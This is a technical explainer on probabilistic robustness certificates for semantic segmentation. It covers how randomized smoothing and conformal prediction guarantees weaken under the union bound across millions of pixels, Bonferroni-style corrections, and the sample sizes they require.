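# Certifying Every Pixel at Once: The Union Bound and Probabilistic Guarantees for Large Outputs

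## What does it mean to certify a network that labels every pixel?

Semantic segmentation is the computer-vision task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. Given a photograph of a street, a segmentation network returns a mask, a grid of the same size in which each cell holds a label such as road, car or pedestrian. Segmentation is a form of dense prediction, in which a model gives an output for every element of its input. Labelling each point of a three-dimensional scan is another example. Hospitals and makers of self-driving cars have uses for segmentation, and in both settings a wrong region in the mask can cause harm.

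A network that labels every pixel makes far more predictions per image than an ordinary image classifier, which makes one. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard benchmark of street scenes from 50 cities, with 19 scored classes. Each image measures 1024 × 2048 pixels, so a network makes 2,097,152 predictions to label one image.

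An adversary can often change the output of either kind of network by adding a perturbation too small for a person to notice. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows a street scene for which such an attack produces a mask very unlike the true one. Researchers have proposed many defences, but a defence that withstands one attack may not withstand others. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes.

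Certifying a network means proving that its predictions are robust instead of searching for attacks that change them. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, define a robustness certificate as a worst-case guarantee that no change to the input within a given radius alters the prediction. Where a method cannot establish such a radius, it abstains. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a network's label can be validly certified even if it mistakes a pavement for road.

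*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three main routes to a certificate. Formal verification computes how far the network's outputs can move over all allowed inputs. It scales badly, and even the leading verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change. This makes certificates very fast to compute (Massena and colleagues need less than 0.1 seconds for a 1024 × 1024 image) but requires a specially designed network. Randomized smoothing works with any network, but it relies on random sampling, so each certificate has some chance of being false. If every certificate were certain, two million of them would also be certain together, but with sampling, the chance that at least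 one is false can grow with the number of certificates, and a mask needs a great many.

### One pixel or all of them

Let α be the chance of error that a user will accept. A per-pixel guarantee means that, for any single pixel chosen in advance, the method issues a false certificate with probability at most α. Under a joint guarantee, all the certificates in the image hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. This keeps the chance of at least one false certificate, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, at or below α.

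A per-pixel guarantee can be much weaker than a guarantee that all the certificates hold together. Suppose α = 0.001 and two procedures each certify every pixel of a Cityscapes image. The first is right at every pixel in 999 runs out of 1,000 and wrong at every pixel in the remaining run. The second issues about 2,097 false certificates in every run, at places that vary from run to run. Both satisfy the per-pixel guarantee exactly, but all the certificates hold together in 99.9% of the first procedure's runs and in none of the second's. A user cannot tell from the per-pixel guarantee alone which situation applies, and the union bound, which adds up the per-pixel risks, gives a limit on the total risk that grows with every pixel.

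Whether this matters in practice depends on what the user does with the mask. The per-pixel version is enough for someone who wants to know roughly what share of an image is stable, because it keeps the expected number of false certificates below 0.1% of the pixels. But a driving system that plans a path across a region of road, or a clinician who measures the outline of a tumour, relies on many pixels at once. Users can't tell false certificates from true ones, and the per-pixel guarantee doesn't prevent the false ones from clustering. A square cluster of 2,097 pixels would measure about 46 × 46, which could cover a distant pedestrian.

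### Randomized smoothing for one label

The method that Cohen and colleagues analysed certifies a single label. It builds a smoothed model from an ordinary network, called the base model. Given an image x, the smoothed model returns the class that the base model is most likely to output when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

This majority vote is stable for a reason that has little to do with neural networks. Let p be the share of noisy copies on which the base model returns the winning class, and let an adversary shift the image by a perturbation δ. The cloud of noisy copies around the shifted image overlaps with the cloud around the original, so the share cannot fall arbitrarily far. Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case. Among all base models with the same p, the one that loses most under the shift has a flat decision boundary at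 right angles to δ, and its share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖δ‖ is the ℓ₂ length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The winning class keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, that is, as long as ‖δ‖ is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16. At a share of one half, the radius is zero. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

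Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run the base model on a small batch of noisy copies and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies.
2. Run it on a fresh and larger batch of n copies, 100,000 in their experiments, and count the votes for the guessed class. Reusing the first batch would bias the test, since the guessed class won there partly by luck.
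3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count. The calculation ensures that the bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class together with the radius R, with the bound in place of p. Otherwise abstain.

Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius. If all 100,000 copies agree and α = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ.

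Here α is an error rate per certification attempt. An attempt goes wrong only when an unlucky draw of noise in step 2 makes the base model look steadier than it is, which produces a radius R that is too large. The draw happens before any attack, so α = 0.001 does not mean that one attack in a thousand gets through. No perturbation shorter than R can succeed unless the draw was misleading, in which case one may succeed, possibly every time it is tried. Nor is α the share of issued certificates that are false. If a method abstains on most inputs, false certificates can make up more than α of the few it issues.

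The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, and the base model may still change its answer on the attacked image. A user who wants the protection has to run the vote again on each new input, and each vote has its own sampling error. Cohen and colleagues add that an adversary can force this prediction step to abstain, even inside the certified radius, by moving the image to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

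### Conformal prediction for one number

Conformal prediction uses a set of past numbers to compute a threshold that the next number will probably not exceed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it with an image classifier and about 500 labelled calibration images that the classifier did not see in training. Each image receives a score, here one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, so a high score marks a bad mistake.

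Let m be the number of calibration examples and ε the miscoverage, the chance of exceeding the threshold that the user will tolerate. The method sorts the m scores from smallest to largest and takes as its threshold the score at rank

ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With m = 500 and ε = 0.1, the product is 450.9 and the threshold is the 451st smallest score. For a new image, the method lists every class whose score would not exceed the threshold, and this list contains the correct class with probability at least 90%.

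*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the guarantee to a single assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite collection. If the new score is ranked among the 500 old ones and there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold any of the 501 ranks, so it falls at or below the 451st with probability 451/501, or 90.02%. The guarantee holds even for a useless classifier, but the lists will be long and uninformative. The required rank can't exceed the number of calibration examples, so a miscoverage of 0.001 requires at least 999 of them.

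The 90% is an average over both calibration sets and new images, but a user has only one calibration set. Coverage is the share of new draws for which the statement holds, given that calibration set. Confidence is the probability, over the draw of the calibration set, that coverage reaches the level the user wants. For independent examples without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. In the example above, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, and the confidence that coverage reaches 90% is only about 52%. Using the 460th smallest score instead of the 451st raises the confidence to about 92%, but it also raises the threshold and makes the lists longer.

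### Three guarantees that sound alike

The theorem places no condition on what the scores measure, so its guarantee can be misread. If the calibration examples are labelled images, the theorem gives a guarantee about labels on new images. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, instead calibrate on randomly perturbed copies of a single image and obtain a guarantee about further perturbed copies of that image. Smoothing gives a third kind of statement. For one pixel, the three statements are as follows.

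| Guarantee | Statement | Source of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every perturbation in a set | With probability at least 1 − α, the smoothed model's label stays the same for every perturbation shorter than R | The noise samples used in certification |
| Perturbations drawn from a stated distribution | With a stated confidence, at least a share 1 − ε of the drawn perturbations leave the base model's label unchanged | The calibration draw (confidence) and the new perturbation (coverage) |
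| Correct labels on new images | With probability at least 1 − ε, the list of classes contains the correct one | The calibration draw and the new image |

A guarantee for randomly drawn perturbations does not cover attacks, because it allows a set of harmful perturbations with total probability up to ε, and an attacker looks for exactly those. It suits sensor noise and other unintentional disturbances, provided that the stated distribution resembles the real one; Hashemi and colleagues use a uniform distribution. Smoothing also tests the base model only on random noise, but its guarantee covers attacks because it applies to the majority vote over the noisy predictions. If those predictions are steady enough, the vote provably resists attack, though the base model itself may not.

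The position of the words "for every" also matters. In an appendix comparing the two approaches, Hashemi and colleagues write that smoothing guarantees, for every input in the ball, that the label is unchanged with at least the stated probability. Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result, that with at least the stated probability, the label is unchanged for every input in the ball at once. Only the stronger guarantee protects against an adversary who knows the certificate before choosing the perturbation.

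Guarantees about correct labels, unlike the other two, need ground truth, and in segmentation the ground truth is itself uncertain. Cordts and colleagues had 30 images labeled twice, by different annotators under the same quality control. The two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding pixels that either annotator had marked as unclear. On a full Cityscapes image, 4% is about 84,000 pixels. A guarantee that every pixel is correct would therefore rely on labels that a second careful annotator would change at tens of thousands of pixels. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it compares the model's output only with its output on the unperturbed image.

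## Why does a guarantee over all pixels weaken as pixels are added?

A joint guarantee fails if even one certificate in the image is false, so adding a pixel can raise the chance of failure but never lower it. The size of the increase depends on how often the new certificate fails in the same runs as the old ones, which is usually unknown. The union bound limits the chance of failure whatever that overlap is. Hashemi and colleagues argue that this bound weakens probabilistic guarantees as the number of pixels grows, and that this explains why such methods generally stay limited to classification. The bound does weaken what a user can prove about the certificates, but the true chance of a false one may be far smaller than the bound.

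### The union bound

Let αᵢ be the probability that the certificate for pixel i is false. For N pixels, the union bound is

P(at least one certificate is false) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N.

All the certificates hold exactly when none is false, which gives a second form:

P(all certificates hold) ≥ 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N).

The proof counts false certificates. Let K be their number in a given run. Each certificate adds one to the count with probability αᵢ, so the average of K over many runs is the sum of the αᵢ. This is true whether or not the certificates fail together, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Now take a second quantity that equals 1 in every run with at least one false certificate and 0 in every other run. It never exceeds K, so its average cannot exceed the average of K. But its average is just the probability of at least one false certificate. In symbols,

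P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K] = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N.

Nothing in the argument depends on networks, noise or the relation between pixels.

Suppose each certificate is false with probability 0.001. For 100 pixels these probabilities sum to 0.1, so all 100 certificates hold with probability at least 0.9. For 500 pixels the guarantee falls to 0.5. At 1,000 pixels the sum reaches 1, and from there on the bound gives no information, since every probability is at most 1. A patch of 1,000 pixels is about 32 × 32 and covers 0.05% of a Cityscapes image.

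### How large the true chance of failure is

A sum above 1 does not mean that a false certificate is likely. The true probability of at least one false certificate lies between two limits:

max αᵢ ≤ P(at least one certificate is false) ≤ min(1, α₁ + … + α_N).

The lower limit holds because the joint guarantee fails whenever the riskiest certificate does. The joint failure probability equals this limit, the largest αᵢ, if all the certificates fail in the same runs, and it equals the upper limit, the sum of the αᵢ, if no two ever fail in the same run. The two imaginary procedures from the previous section have failure probabilities of 0.001 and 1, the two ends of this range.

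An exact formula shows where a real case falls between the limits. The average of K is the probability of a bad run, meaning one with at least one false certificate, multiplied by the average number of false certificates in a bad run. Rearranging gives

P(K ≥ 1) = E[K] / E[K | K ≥ 1].

For a fixed error rate per pixel, then, clustering makes bad runs rarer and each bad run worse.

Take a Cityscapes image with 2,097,152 pixels and a failure probability of one in a million for each certificate. The expected number of false certificates is 2.1 per run, however the failures are related, and the union bound is useless because 2.1 is greater than 1. The true chance of failure could be almost anything:

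| Relation between the failures | Chance of at least one false certificate | Average number of false certificates in a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Spread as evenly as possible over the runs | 1 | 2.1 |
| Independent | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 independent blocks of identical pixels | 0.001 | about 2,100 |
| Identical for all pixels | 0.000001 | 2,097,152 |

If failures are independent, the chance that every certificate holds is 0.999999^2,097,152, or about 0.12. In the case with blocks, each group of about 2,097 pixels holds or fails as a unit, so there are only 1,000 separate events, and the chance that at least one fails is about 1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.001. A real mask probably resembles the blocks more than independent pixels, since neighbouring pixels on the same object tend to change label together. The figure of 1,000 blocks is only illustrative, though, and nobody can determine the true number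 from a mask.

Assuming that pixels fail independently would tighten the bound very little. For 100 independent pixels, each with a 0.001 chance of failure, the true chance that at least one fails is 0.095, against a bound of 0.1. For 1,000 pixels it is 0.63, against a bound of 1. This is the worst case, because the union bound (capped at 1) is at most 1.58 times the true chance when failures are independent. So if the bound is far above the true chance for a set of certificates, their failures must tend to occur together.

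### Why smoothing tests on one image are dependent

Randomized smoothing is likely to produce clustered failures because all the pixels share the same noisy copies of the image. An unlucky draw of noise that makes one pixel look too stable can do the same to its neighbours. A segmentation network labels every pixel of a copy in a single pass, so each copy supplies one vote for every pixel, and Fischer and colleagues point out that reusing the copies in this way reduces computation. Separate batches of 100 copies for each pixel of a Cityscapes image would require about 210 million passes. At the half-second per pass that Fischer and colleagues measured for their network, one image would take a graphics card more than three years.

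However, sharing noisy copies does not guarantee that errors coincide. Suppose the method guesses "road" for two pixels, and each noisy copy changes exactly one of them, chosen at random, to another class. Each pixel is then road on half of the copies on average. A batch with too many road votes at one pixel must have too few at the other, so the two certificates are never false in the same run, and the chance that at least one is false is the sum of their separate chances. Real pixels are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, but a guarantee has to cover it unless someone can rule it out.

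The union bound requires no knowledge of how the tests depend on each other, which is why it is used even though they are plainly dependent. But the user must then assume the worst arrangement of failures consistent with the per-pixel error rates.

The bound is also pessimistic for a reason unrelated to dependence. The user of a smoothing method knows only an upper limit on each αᵢ, and many pixels may be far below it. At an error rate of 0.001, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies gives a lower bound of only 0.99993, as calculated earlier. A pixel that keeps its label on a larger share of all possible noisy copies therefore cannot receive a false certificate. Many pixels in the middle of a wide road may be this stable, but each still adds 0.001 to the sum because 100,000 copies are too few to prove that stability.

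### The Bonferroni correction

If the sum of the risks is too large, each risk can be made smaller. The Bonferroni correction does this by testing each of N pixels at level α/N. The N risks then add up to at most α, so the family-wise error rate is at most α, however the pixels depend on one another.

For a Cityscapes image and α = 0.001, each pixel has to pass a test with an error rate of 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in two billion. The guarantee for all two million pixels is then as strong as the original guarantee for one. A joint guarantee therefore weakens with the number of pixels only if the error rate per pixel stays fixed. With the correction, the individual tests need more noisy copies or leave more pixels without a certificate.

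The levels can differ between pixels as long as they add up to α. A driving system could reserve half of α for 100,000 pixels of road directly ahead and divide the other half among the rest of the image. Each reserved pixel would get a level of 5 × 10⁻⁹, about ten times its level under an equal split, while every other pixel would get roughly half its equal-split level. The designer has to fix the levels before counting the votes used in the tests. Otherwise the method could assign the largest levels to pixels whose good results were due to chance.

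Could a cleverer rule allow a higher level than α/N? Not if it must use one fixed level for all pixels and hold under every kind of dependence, because when no two certificates ever fail together, the chance of failure is exactly N times the level. Assuming independence changes almost nothing. The permitted level becomes

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N),

which for a Cityscapes image and α = 0.001 is only 0.05% higher than α/N. Holm's correction, which adjusts the levels to the strength of the evidence at the other pixels, can certify more without any assumption about dependence.

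Knowing about clustering would help much more. If the image consisted of 1,000 independent blocks of identical pixels, tests at α/N would give a true family-wise error rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 2,100 times lower than the 0.001 the user was willing to accept. Some statistical methods estimate the dependence between tests by resampling the data, but Fischer and colleagues judge them generally infeasible for large N.

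### From one image to many

A correction for the pixels of one image does not cover other images. Fischer and colleagues certified 100 Cityscapes images, keeping the family-wise error rate of each at 0.001. By the union bound, the chance of a false certificate somewhere in the 100 images is at most 0.1, so all the certificates hold with probability at least 0.9. Failures are also less likely to cluster across images than across pixels. If each image has its own noise, failures in different images are independent. If each image also used its full allowance of 0.001, the true chance of at least one failure would be 0.095, close to the bound.

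A camera that records ten frames per second produces 1,000 images in 100 seconds, and by then the bound for the whole recording has reached 1. To keep a fixed total for an endless stream, a system would have to apply ever-stricter levels. For example, it could give the k-th image the level α/(k(k + 1)), since these levels never add up to more than α. With α = 0.001, the thousandth image would receive about 10⁻⁹, which the system would then have to divide among two million pixels. However, for a car that acts on one frame at a time, a guarantee that all the certificates in that frame hold together may matter much more than one that covers the entire journey.

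Conformal prediction's guarantee also weakens as it covers more new examples, even though they all share one threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the miscoverage for a single example is ε, the prediction sets for k independent new examples all contain the correct answers with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Under mild conditions, the probability approaches this bound as the calibration set grows, and they conclude that one cannot do much better than a union bound. In the earlier example with 500 calibration images and ε = 0.1, the lists for ten new images all contain the correct answer with probability 35.3%, compared with 34.9% if the failures were independent. To raise this probability to 90%, the user would have to reduce ε to about 0.01.

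Sharing helps so little here because most of the randomness comes from the new images, which are independent of each other. In smoothing, all of the randomness comes from the noise, which is shared by all the pixels of an image. The joint error rate could therefore more easily fall well below the union bound in smoothing, although this is not guaranteed.

### Counting errors over a test set

Cohen and colleagues faced the problem of many certificates before anyone applied their method to segmentation, because they certified whole collections of images, each with one label. They used 500 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, and the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. With an error rate of 0.001 per image, the union bound on the chance of any false certificate is 0.5 for the ImageNet photographs and 10 for CIFAR-10. The second bound is useless because a probability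 can't exceed 1.

They did not correct for this with a union bound, because they wanted to know something else. Their measure of performance was the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly and robustly at a given radius, and a few false certificates barely change a share. If an image does not meet this standard, the procedure counts it by mistake with probability at most α, where α is the error rate per image. The mistakes on different images are independent, so their total is unlikely to be much larger than expected. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities can stray above its average, makes this precise. If the procedure counts a share A of T test images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ,

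true share ≥ [A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/T) − ln(1/ρ)/(3T)] / (1 − α).

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues counted 49% of the images as certified at a radius of 0.5. With α = ρ = 0.001 and T = 500, the formula gives a lower limit of 48.0%. For 10,000 images, the correction would shrink to about 0.2 percentage points. Because this limit allows a small proportion of the certificates to be false, it tightens as the test set grows, whereas a union bound weakens. Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected results for the 500 ImageNet images, found the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected figures in the rest of their experiments. The limit applies to one radius at a time, so a guarantee covering several radii would need a further correction.

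The inequality requires mistakes to be independent. Using separate noise for each test image ensures this across images, but pixels that share their noise do not make independent mistakes. In the extreme case where all pixels fail together, the number of false certificates in an image is either zero or two million, and averaging over more pixels does not reduce this variation.

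## How many more samples does a larger output need?

The number of samples needed to test each of N pixels at the Bonferroni level α/N depends on the kind of test. For votes over noisy copies, the number grows with the logarithm of N, and a full Cityscapes image needs only three to four times as many copies as a single label. For conformal thresholds set separately for each output, the number grows in proportion to N, and the same image needs about 21 million calibration examples. Except where a paper is named, the sample counts that follow come from formulas, not experiments. Unless stated otherwise, α = 0.001 and N = 2,097,152.

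### When every vote agrees

Fischer and colleagues certify a pixel only if its winning class has a share p of all possible noisy copies that exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold is the same for every pixel, so every certified pixel has the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). A false certificate requires a pixel with p ≤ τ to collect enough votes by luck. If p ≤ τ, then n independent copies all vote for the class with probability at most τⁿ. A unanimous vote is therefore enough evidence when τⁿ ≤ α/N. Taking logarithms gives

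n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

Each further vote multiplies the chance of a lucky run by τ, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Doubling the number of pixels halves the error rate permitted for each pixel, which requires 2.4 more copies at τ = 0.75 or 13.5 more at τ = 0.95. A Cityscapes image has exactly 2²¹ pixels, which is 21 doublings from a single label. Going from one label to the full image raises ln(N/α) from 6.9 to 21.5, so the minimum number of copies rises by a factor of 3.1 at any threshold.

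| Threshold τ | Radius | Minimum copies, one label | Minimum copies, full image | Copies used by Fischer and colleagues | Votes needed from those copies, one label | Votes needed, full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67σ | 25 | 75 | 100 | 89 | 98 |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 66 | 204 | 300 | 286 | 297 |
| 0.95 | 1.64σ | 135 | 419 | 500 | 490 | 499 |

The last two columns come from the exact binomial distribution with the Bonferroni correction. The sample sizes that Fischer and colleagues chose all exceed the minimum for a full image, but they allow little disagreement among the copies. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel tested alone can pass with up to 11 dissenting votes, while a pixel tested as part of a full image can pass with at most two.

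The formula also explains a sudden failure in their experiments. When Fischer and colleagues raised τ using 300 copies per Cityscapes image, certified accuracy fell slowly up to τ = 0.92, then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to a sample too small to certify even the pixels that the network always labels correctly. Setting τ³⁰⁰ equal to α/N puts the limit at τ = 0.931. At τ = 0.92 a pixel can still pass with 299 of the 300 votes, but above 0.931 even 300 are too few. Holm's correction, which they used here, cannot help, because it tests the pixel with the strongest evidence at α/N and stops if that pixel fails. For a single label, the limit would be 0.977.

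A similar drop occurs in ordinary classification, where certified accuracy falls to zero at the largest radius that a unanimous vote can prove. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) makes the drop more gradual by adding a random number to the test. The standard test is stricter than necessary because vote counts are whole numbers, and the random number lets the test use all of the permitted error. With 300 copies and τ = 0.94, this would certify about 5% of the unanimous pixels in a Cityscapes image, while the standard test certifies none.

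### Pixels near the threshold

A pixel with p = 0.80 will almost never produce a unanimous vote over hundreds of copies. The test then has to distinguish 0.80 from τ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of the sample it needs. If the true share is at most τ, the observed share exceeds τ by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α/N, with t = p − τ, gives

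n ≥ ln(N/α) / (2(p − τ)²).

For p = 0.80 and τ = 0.75, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,400 copies for one label and 4,300 for a full image. The exact binomial test is less cautious and requires roughly 700 and 2,700. The correction therefore multiplies the sample size by nearly 4 under the exact test, compared with 3.1 under Hoeffding's inequality.

These counts are enough only if the observed share is 0.80 or higher, which happens about half the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, certifying such a pixel in at least 99% of runs takes about 4,600 copies for one label and 9,200 for the image. The increase is now only twofold because part of the sample is needed to avoid missing a good pixel, and that part does not depend on N.

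The number of copies needed depends far more on the distance between p and the threshold τ than on the number of pixels. If p is 0.76 instead of 0.80, the gap is five times smaller and the method needs 25 times as many copies, about 35,000 for one label and 107,000 for the image. If a pixel's p is at or below τ, no number of copies can give it a valid certificate at that radius.

When the gap is wide, a very small error rate can require few samples. In an example from Voráček, 1,000 samples are enough to tell a share of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Another 74 would reduce it to the 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ that a Cityscapes pixel requires.

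The required sample also grows slowly when geneticists test many positions in the genome at once. *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error* compares two corrected significance levels for one such study design. Tightening the level from 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.08 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of almost 15, raises the required sample by 17%, from 5,270 to 6,160. The ratio of the two levels' logarithms predicts an 18% increase.

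### The loss of radius at a fixed sample size

A user who cannot afford more copies can accept a smaller radius instead. In the original procedure of Cohen and colleagues, where each input has its own radius, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound on p of α^(1/n). Replacing α with α/N gives the largest radius that a pixel in a full image can receive:

R = σΦ⁻¹((α/N)^(1/n)).

| Copies n | Largest radius, one label | Largest radius, full image | Loss |
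|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.87σ | 42% |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.03σ | 18% |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.86σ | 11% |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.52σ | 8% |

For unanimous pixels, the correction has the same effect as discarding about two thirds of the copies. This matters most when there are few copies. With many copies, the radius grows so slowly that losing two thirds of them changes it little, but making up even that small loss takes many more copies. A radius of 4σ, for example, takes about 218,000 copies for one label and 678,000 for a full image. Cohen and colleagues varied α in their ImageNet experiments and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it.

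Pixels with divided votes can lose much more. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that reducing the sample size equally for every input shrinks the radii by unpredictable amounts, and the correction has a similar effect. Suppose 80 of 100 copies vote for the winning class. For one label, the lower bound on p is 0.65 and the radius is about 0.4σ. For a full image, the bound falls just below one half, so the pixel gets no certificate. With 80,000 votes from 100,000 copies, the radius would fall only from 0.83σ to 0.81σ.

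Levels as strict as α/N also make it unsafe to issue certificates using a common shortcut, which is to approximate the distribution of the observed share with a normal curve. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses this convenient approximation to analyze small samples. If 99 of 100 copies agree, a normal approximation based on the observed share gives a lower bound of about 0.93, while the exact bound is 0.78. The approximation is worst in the far tail of the distribution, which is the part a corrected test depends on.

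### Why separate conformal thresholds need millions of examples

Conformal prediction can also cover many outputs through a union bound. *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (2025) sets out the procedure: divide the miscoverage ε by the number of outputs, then compute a separate threshold for each output from its own calibration scores. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the same correction as a way to ensure joint coverage. As before, the rank of each threshold cannot exceed the number of calibration examples m, so N outputs require

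m ≥ N/ε − 1.

At ε = 0.1, a single output needs nine calibration examples, while a Cityscapes image needs at least 20,971,519. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples sufficient for most purposes, but at ε = 0.1 that is enough for at most 100 outputs, or a patch of 10 × 10 pixels.

With fewer examples than the minimum, the guarantee still holds but is uninformative. A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new score is by its rank among the calibration scores, and the formula given by Angelopoulos and colleagues has a smallest possible value of 1/(m + 1). *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) applies the Bonferroni correction to a batch of separate examples by keeping every class whose p-value exceeds the corrected level. If this rule were applied to pixels with too few calibration examples, it would keep all 19 Cityscapes classes at every pixel. In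 *Batch Predictive Inference*, Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2024) also study batches of separate examples and report that baseline methods fail when the calibration set is about the size of the batch or smaller.

A guarantee about correct labels would need 21 million labelled images. A guarantee about random perturbations of one image would need the same number of perturbed copies. These don't need labels, but processing them would take about four months at half a second per pass. At the same speed, the 75 copies needed for a unanimous vote at τ = 0.75 take less than a minute.

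Ranks can give very small p-values in designs other than conformal prediction. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* compares two groups of samples on 50 variables. With six samples per group, the smallest corrected p-value is 0.108, so no variable can be significant at the 5% level. That figure matches a calculation from the 924 ways to divide 12 samples into two equal groups: 2/924 × 50 = 0.108. The number of divisions grows exponentially with group size, so 15 samples per group would make a significant result possible even with two million variables. Conformal prediction compares a single new example with m old ones, so there are only m + 1 possible ranks.

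The two methods need different numbers of samples because they divide different quantities by N. The vote test divides α, the chance that an unlucky sample misleads the user, but the user still tests only whether a pixel keeps its label on more than, say, 75% of noisy copies. The corrected conformal method divides ε, the share of new examples allowed to exceed the threshold. This requires a much stronger guarantee for each output, that it fails on fewer than one new example in 21 million. No method can confirm a failure rate that low from a few hundred examples without assumptions about the unseen ones.

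If the two methods exchange tasks, their sample requirements reverse. To show that each pixel keeps its label on all but a fraction ε/N of noisy copies, a vote test would need τ = 1 − ε/N. With ε = 0.1, that would take about 450 million copies, even with a unanimous vote. If a conformal method instead sets each output's threshold to the largest of m independent calibration scores, the probability that a given threshold's coverage falls below 1 − ε is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With ε = 0.1, only 204 examples are enough to give all two million thresholds at least 90% coverage, with 99.9% confidence. However, each output could still fail on up to 10% of new examples, and if different outputs failed on different examples, almost every new example would contain a failure.

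The number of samples needed grows linearly with the number of outputs when each output gets its own threshold. Calibrating one score for the whole image avoids this growth. The method in *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks* (Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert, 2026) needs only 20 calibration images for an error level of 0.05, but it controls the average share of missed foreground pixels rather than the chance of any error.

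### Is testing at α/N "prohibitively expensive"?

Fischer and colleagues write that testing each pixel at α/N becomes "prohibitively expensive" because the number of copies must grow to prevent abstention. This is consistent with a formula in which two million pixels need only three times as many copies as one, because their remark concerns a simple method that abstains on the entire image if one pixel abstains. Its sample therefore has to be large enough for the most ambiguous pixel, and a mask with two million pixels is likely to contain some that are nearly tied.

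Suppose the worst pixel has p = 0.51 and the method has to show that p exceeds one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, the corrected test needs about 107,000 copies, which take 15 hours at half a second per pass. The uncorrected test needs about 35,000 copies and almost five hours. At p = 0.501, both tests would take 100 times as long. The remark is right about the method it describes, but the ambiguous pixel accounts for most of the running time. A method that can abstain on single pixels, like the one Fischer and colleagues go on to propose, doesn't need enough copies to decide the hardest ones.

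Their results suggest that such pixels are a minority. Replacing Holm's correction with the stricter Bonferroni correction left at most 0.3% more of the Cityscapes pixels without a certificate when the network ran at a single image scale, and 1.7% more when it combined several scales. Fischer and colleagues take this to mean that most pixels lie far from the threshold.

Adaptive sampling, which stops once the evidence is clear, saves less computation for a mask than for a single label. On CIFAR-10, the best method that Voráček tested needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was robust at a radius of 0.5, compared with the usual 100,000. In segmentation, each pass labels every pixel, so continuing for one undecided pixel takes as much computation as continuing for two million.

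The pass itself also takes a lot of time. On full-size Cityscapes images, Fischer and colleagues report 93 seconds for 100 copies and 205 seconds for 300, or about 0.56 seconds for each additional copy. At that rate, the 50 extra copies that the correction requires at τ = 0.75 add 28 seconds, and the 284 extra copies at τ = 0.95 add 159 seconds. Some of the remaining time could be avoided. At a quarter of the full scale, a run with 100 copies took 70 seconds, and they spent about 30 seconds per image on p-values. Since 100 votes can produce only 101 different counts, a program could calculate 101 p-values once and look up the right one for each pixel.

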